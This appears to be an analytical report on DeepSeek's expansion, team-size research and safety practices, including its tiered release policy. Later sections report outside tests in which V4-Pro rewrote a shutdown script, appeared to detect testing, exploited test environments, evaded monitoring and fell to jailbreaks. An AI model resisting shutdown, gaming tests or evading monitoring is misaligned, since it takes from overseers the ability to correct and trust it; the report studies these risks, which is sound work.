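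Liang describes his staff as ordinary people and says DeepSeek's advantage lies in how it organises and motivates them. If he is right, the company can hire more ordinary people without losing much, and lower technical standards may be less of a danger than damage to the organisation. However, rivals reportedly offer his staff tens of millions of yuan, so selection probably matters more than he suggests.

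Zimubang cites Google as a warning. Google's researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but the company fell behind in coding agents. Zimubang blames the many layers of management between Google's labs and its products. It also cites Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, who left in 2021 because decisions took too long. Google spent $2.7 billion to bring him back, but he left for OpenAI in 2026.

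This example is better evidence that large companies release products slowly than that they do poor research. Google kept making important discoveries as it grew, and by the end of 2026 its Gemini 4 was among the world's strongest models. Google is also far larger than DeepSeek plans to become. According to TMTPost, OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and Anthropic about 2,500, so even a DeepSeek of 1,000 people would be less than half the size of either.

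Moonshot is a closer comparison. It reportedly stayed at about 300 people after Kimi K3 succeeded, but that does not show that expanding would have made its research worse.

### What research on team size shows

The best-known study of this question, *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019), examined more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. Small teams more often introduced new directions, while large teams more often developed existing ones.

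They measured this with a disruption score. If later papers cite a paper without citing the earlier work it builds on, it has probably replaced that work. If they cite both, it has probably extended it. The score is:

(papers citing only the new work − papers citing both) ÷ all papers citing the new work, the earlier work or both

If 60 later papers cite only the new work, 20 cite both and 20 cite only the earlier work, the score is (60 − 20) ÷ 100, or 0.4. A score of 1 means the new work has completely displaced the earlier work in citations, and −1 means every later paper cites both.

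The same people tended to produce less disruptive work when they moved to larger teams. Any difference in the subjects large teams choose explained only a small part of why their work was less disruptive.

A later study suggests that a team's structure matters as well as its size. *Flat teams drive scientific innovation* (Xu, Wu and Evans, 2022) estimates the share of members who had a leading role in each of the teams behind about 16 million papers. Hierarchical teams produced less novel work than flat ones, even when comparing the same person's work in teams of the same size. This supports Liang's plan to keep some departments flat.

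However, *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2025) disputes how these studies measure disruption. Papers now have longer reference lists, so later authors are more likely to cite both a paper and something it cites, which lowers that paper's disruption score even if it is just as original. After adjusting for this, Petersen and his colleagues found that team size had very little effect, and that the effect reversed for teams of eight or more, with larger teams scoring slightly higher.

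These studies counted the people who worked on a single paper, patent or program, not the people in a company. By that measure, DeepSeek already had a very large team for V4, whose report lists nearly 300 contributors, while MLA started with one person. The research gives DeepSeek a reason to keep its exploratory teams small and flat, but it does not show that the whole company should stay small, since a company of 1,000 can contain many teams of five. It also provides little evidence about the engineers, whose main job is to make existing systems work better.

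### How outsiders could tell

The number of people leaving would be one sign. If DeepSeek marks former employees in its V5 report as it did in the V4 report, readers can compare the two. Departures among people who worked on several earlier models would be the most worrying. But few departures would not prove that researchers were happy, because some may be staying only until they can sell their shares.

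Liang also told investors that a new version every two to three months was a comfortable pace. DeepSeek roughly kept to this in 2026. It released V4 in April and the full versions of V4-Flash and V4-Pro by early September, then began testing V4.1 Flash on 8 September. Most of the new staff could have contributed little to these models. A longer gap in 2027 might mean that decisions had become slower, but it could also result from a shortage of chips or trouble training on Huawei's. Releases with fewer new methods and more small improvements would support the critics even if DeepSeek kept to its schedule.

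Fewer long outages would suggest the engineers were doing what DeepSeek hired them to do. The case for growth would be much stronger if researchers also kept publishing ideas that began outside assigned projects.

The share of new staff in research will be harder to judge, because job advertisements do not show whom DeepSeek hired. A prospectus should give a better breakdown, but readers will need to check its definitions, because a company can count an engineer who maintains its servers as research and development staff.

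## What is known of DeepSeek's safety work as it grows?

In June DeepSeek advertised for legal staff, data-centre planners and specialists in medicine, but press accounts of the notice mention no jobs in AI safety, dangerous-capability testing or security. Tao's account of the September call mentions none either. Cui said evaluation tasks were among the fast-growing workloads, but at an AI company evaluation usually means measuring how well a model performs.

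DeepSeek has a safety team, which supplies members to a new ethics committee, according to Liu Xiaojie. The June promise to at least double every department would cover the team if it counts as a department. The reports do not give the team's size, and job lists don't show it because they list only vacancies.

Some safety work may also happen under other job titles. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the DSec platform can run an agent in its own virtual machine for stronger isolation, and it records every command the agent runs. The log lets interrupted training resume and also lets engineers trace what an agent did. The people DeepSeek wanted to hire for DSec in September could therefore make its agents easier to contain.

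### What DeepSeek published before December

The V4 technical report has no section on safety. Its tests cover knowledge, reasoning, coding, long documents and agent tasks, and the limitations it discusses are a complicated design and unstable training. DeepSeek disclosed more about R1's safety in an evaluation published with its 2025 *Nature* paper. The evaluation rated the model's safety as moderate on its own and better with the company's filters.

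DeepSeek may have done more testing than it published. According to DigiTimes, the South China Morning Post cited unnamed sources in September 2025 as saying that the company had completed an evaluation of severe risks. The evaluation's scope and timing are unknown. Experts said that Chinese companies avoid publishing risk findings that could damage market confidence. The lack of a published test is therefore weak evidence that DeepSeek did not test, but outsiders can learn little from unpublished results.

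In December 2024, DeepSeek was also one of 17 Chinese companies that signed voluntary safety commitments drawn up by the country's AI Industry Alliance.

### The policy of 3 December 2026

DeepSeek has published a 12-page summary of its policy on dangerous capabilities. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, which includes models that copy or improve themselves. DeepSeek will decide separately whether to offer a model online and whether to publish its weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

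For each risk, DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading closed ones. The result puts the model in one of three tiers:

| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Analysis of how close the model comes to a "red line" (an unacceptable level of risk), measures to reduce the risk, and approval by the ethics committee |
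| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | The committee's approval, and an analysis showing a documented safety margin below the red line |

In every tier, DeepSeek must test the model without its server-side filters, because downloaded copies do not include them. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability, Ifeng Tech reports. DeepSeek also promises to publish a model card, a short description of the model and its risks, with every general-purpose release, according to Zhidx.

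The tiers are relative, so a model's tier can change even if the model does not. Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 60 on a test of hacking ability and the best closed model scores 80. A DeepSeek model that scores 65 is in L2. If a competitor then releases an open-weight model that scores 70, DeepSeek's model drops to L1.

A reasonable argument for this is that once attackers can download a model that scores 70, one that scores 65 gives them little new. But if several companies reason this way, each release lowers the barrier for the next, and together they can reach a dangerous level without any one company taking a large step. The red lines should prevent this, but only L2 and L3 models must undergo red-line analysis.

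DeepSeek relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits, and it does not promise to publish its full analysis of an L3 model. ChinaTechNews therefore thinks organisations abroad may still have to run their own tests.

The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It may invite outside experts. DeepSeek says that the people who evaluate safety will be independent of those who manage releases, which should help. But Liang controls nearly all the votes in the company, and no report describes a way for the committee to resist him. Liu Xiaojie doubts more generally whether AI companies will keep voluntary promises that conflict with their commercial interests.

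### What outside testers found

The newest outside assessment is Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published on 26 November. Concordia, a Chinese AI safety organisation, tested the August version of V4-Pro with and without filters. It compared the model with DeepSeek's April version and with models from Zhipu, Moonshot and OpenAI.

Concordia found that V4-Pro's dangerous abilities were weaker than those of the best open-weight and best closed models in every area it tested. The model could help someone find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology tests and could make certain laboratory work easier for people without the usual knowledge. It had only a limited ability to copy or improve itself.

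The model's behaviour was more worrying than its abilities. In the relevant cases, it rewrote a script meant to shut it down 40 per cent of the time without filters and 12 per cent of the time with them. Concordia also tried *jailbreaks*, attempts to get a model to break its safety rules, and adapted them as the model responded. These lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the kind of risk. Filters improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points.

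The 40 per cent shutdown figure may not be the model's true rate, because Concordia noticed that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. The true rate could be higher if the model behaves better when it detects a test, or lower if it treats an obvious test as a puzzle to solve.

DeepSeek commissioned the assessment, so Concordia may have had a reason to be lenient. The two agreed the payment in advance, and Concordia says that DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. The unflattering results suggest that these safeguards worked. A less obvious problem is that DeepSeek's policy draws on red lines from a framework that Concordia wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, so Concordia both helped to set the standard and tested a model for the company that adopted it.

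Based on Concordia's findings, V4-Pro would probably fall into L1 and need only the standard assessment. The tiers depend on what a model can do, so V4-Pro's weak resistance to jailbreaks and shutdown would have to come up in that assessment. Concordia's results came out more than two months after DeepSeek released the full version of V4-Pro, too late to affect the release decision.

A second Chinese group, Fangcun AI, reached similar conclusions in October. Reuters' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), as carried by AsiaOne, reports that DeepSeek's latest model had stronger safety controls than earlier ones but could still disable shutdown software, exploit gaps in monitoring and follow deceptive instructions during long tasks. Because two separate groups have found problems with shutdown, the result is less likely to come from the design of a single test.

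*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), from the same month, suggests that such weaknesses are not unique to DeepSeek. It used the older DeepSeek-V3.2 to plan the actions of agents acting in a physical environment. Under five kinds of jailbreak, an average of 42 per cent of malicious instructions to DeepSeek led to the harmful outcome, compared with 48 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The best protective system cut DeepSeek's figure to 15 per cent. Both models were well behind the best of late 2026, so the comparison is weak evidence about current models.

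### A failing grade

DeepSeek received an F in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), down from a D six months earlier. The index grades companies rather than single models, and seven experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators. DeepSeek averaged 0.47 on a scale that runs to 4.3 and came eighth, ahead of only the French company Mistral. Anthropic came first with a C+.

DeepSeek got a D− for current harms and for sharing information, and an F in the other four areas: risk assessment, safety frameworks, existential safety, and governance. The institute recommended that DeepSeek publish a safety framework, do its own safety research rather than simply follow government rules, and adopt a whistleblower policy.

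The index uses evidence collected up to 3 June, so it includes neither the Concordia assessment nor the December policy. Both should raise DeepSeek's next grade for risk assessment and safety frameworks. Press accounts of the policy do not mention whistleblowers.

The institute relied mainly on public information, and DeepSeek did not answer its questionnaire. The institute admits that this makes it hard to tell poor safety work from poor disclosure, which is a serious problem with a company as quiet as DeepSeek. Some indicators reflect the institute's own views. For example, companies get credit for endorsing a statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, and DeepSeek's stated goal is AGI. The institute tried to be fair to Chinese companies by giving the graders a summary of Chinese regulation, and one of the seven graders works in Beijing.

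### Can the American government's tests be trusted?

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, tested V4-Pro in April. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* estimates that the model was about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek's own technical report puts the gap at three to six months on reasoning tasks. CAISI used nine tests of ability. On the hacking test, it estimated V4-Pro's score at 32 per cent, against 71 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It reported no tests of whether the model refuses harmful requests.

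An earlier CAISI study did look at safety. NIST's 2025 *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* concluded that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost and security, and that their security weaknesses and censorship could put users and US national security at risk.

The obvious objection is that the American government wants American companies to win, and a bad result for DeepSeek helps them. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) shows that interest in a November report. It warns that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss, and its first set of recommendations is to build an American alternative.

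CAISI took some steps against bias in 2026. It chose its tests before seeing the results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. It also reported a finding unfavorable to American companies, that V4-Pro was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. But two of the tests are not public, so DeepSeek cannot fully check the result.

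Concordia's findings best answer the objection. Concordia is a Chinese organisation that DeepSeek paid, and it also found that V4-Pro trailed the leading models and had weak safeguards against deliberate attack.

### Should DeepSeek publish its weights?

A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, block users, repair a fault for everyone at once or withdraw the model. Once DeepSeek publishes the weights, it can't do any of this for copies that other people run. If it later fixes the shutdown problem, anyone who prefers the old version can keep using it.

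People who download a model can also retrain it to refuse less. Concordia tested V4-Pro only through an API, so even its results without filters may understate what a determined person could do with the weights. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* argues that such misuse is nearly impossible to prevent with current techniques. It cites the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. After the model's release, people discovered that it could produce images of child sexual abuse. It was eventually taken down, but copies kept circulating.

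Transformer accepts that V3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous and that there were few known cases of serious harm from DeepSeek's models. It argues that some model will eventually be dangerous, and that a company that has not tested for this will find out too late.

DeepSeek argues that open weights speed up research and let outsiders inspect how its models behave. Anyone can test a published model without the company's permission and keep testing that version after the company replaces it. A hospital or bank can also use the model to look for security flaws in its own software without sending the code to another company.

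The case for publishing V4-Pro is stronger than the case for withholding it. Concordia found at least one more capable open-weight model in every risk area, so withholding V4-Pro would have done little to stop an attacker and would have deprived researchers of a useful model to study. That argument will no longer hold once DeepSeek takes the lead among open-weight models. Liang reportedly told investors that he wanted to cut the gap with American models to six months and then three, and the company is buying chips to attempt it. The stricter tiers will matter most for V5 and its successors, and no model has yet tested them in public.

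### Models that help to build the next model

Liang wants each model to serve DeepSeek's own developers first, and they were already using V4-Pro by April. In the V4 report, DeepSeek describes a survey of 85 of its developers and researchers who used V4-Pro for coding in their daily work. Of these, 52 per cent said it was ready to be their main coding model, and another 39 per cent leaned towards yes. They also complained that it made trivial mistakes and misread instructions.

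DeepSeek also trained V4 using the model's judgements of its own answers. For tasks that a program cannot easily check, V4 judged its answers against written criteria, and DeepSeek trained its judgement at the same time. This needs far less human labelling, but if the model has a blind spot, it may approve its own mistakes, and training would then reinforce them.

Concordia observed a related habit in V4-Pro, which sometimes looked up an answer or exploited a weakness in the test environment instead of solving the problem. Few of these attempts amounted to a real shortcut. The same habit could do more damage in a model that helps with AI research. For example, the model might change the test when asked to improve the next model's score.

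DeepSeek's policy counts self-improvement as a risk, but the approval steps described in the press apply only to releases, either online or as weights. Before releasing a model, DeepSeek can use it for months to work on its successor. The reports mention no separate approval for this internal use and no rule for pausing training. Some American competitors have gone further, at least for now. Liu Xiaojie reports that OpenAI paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January.
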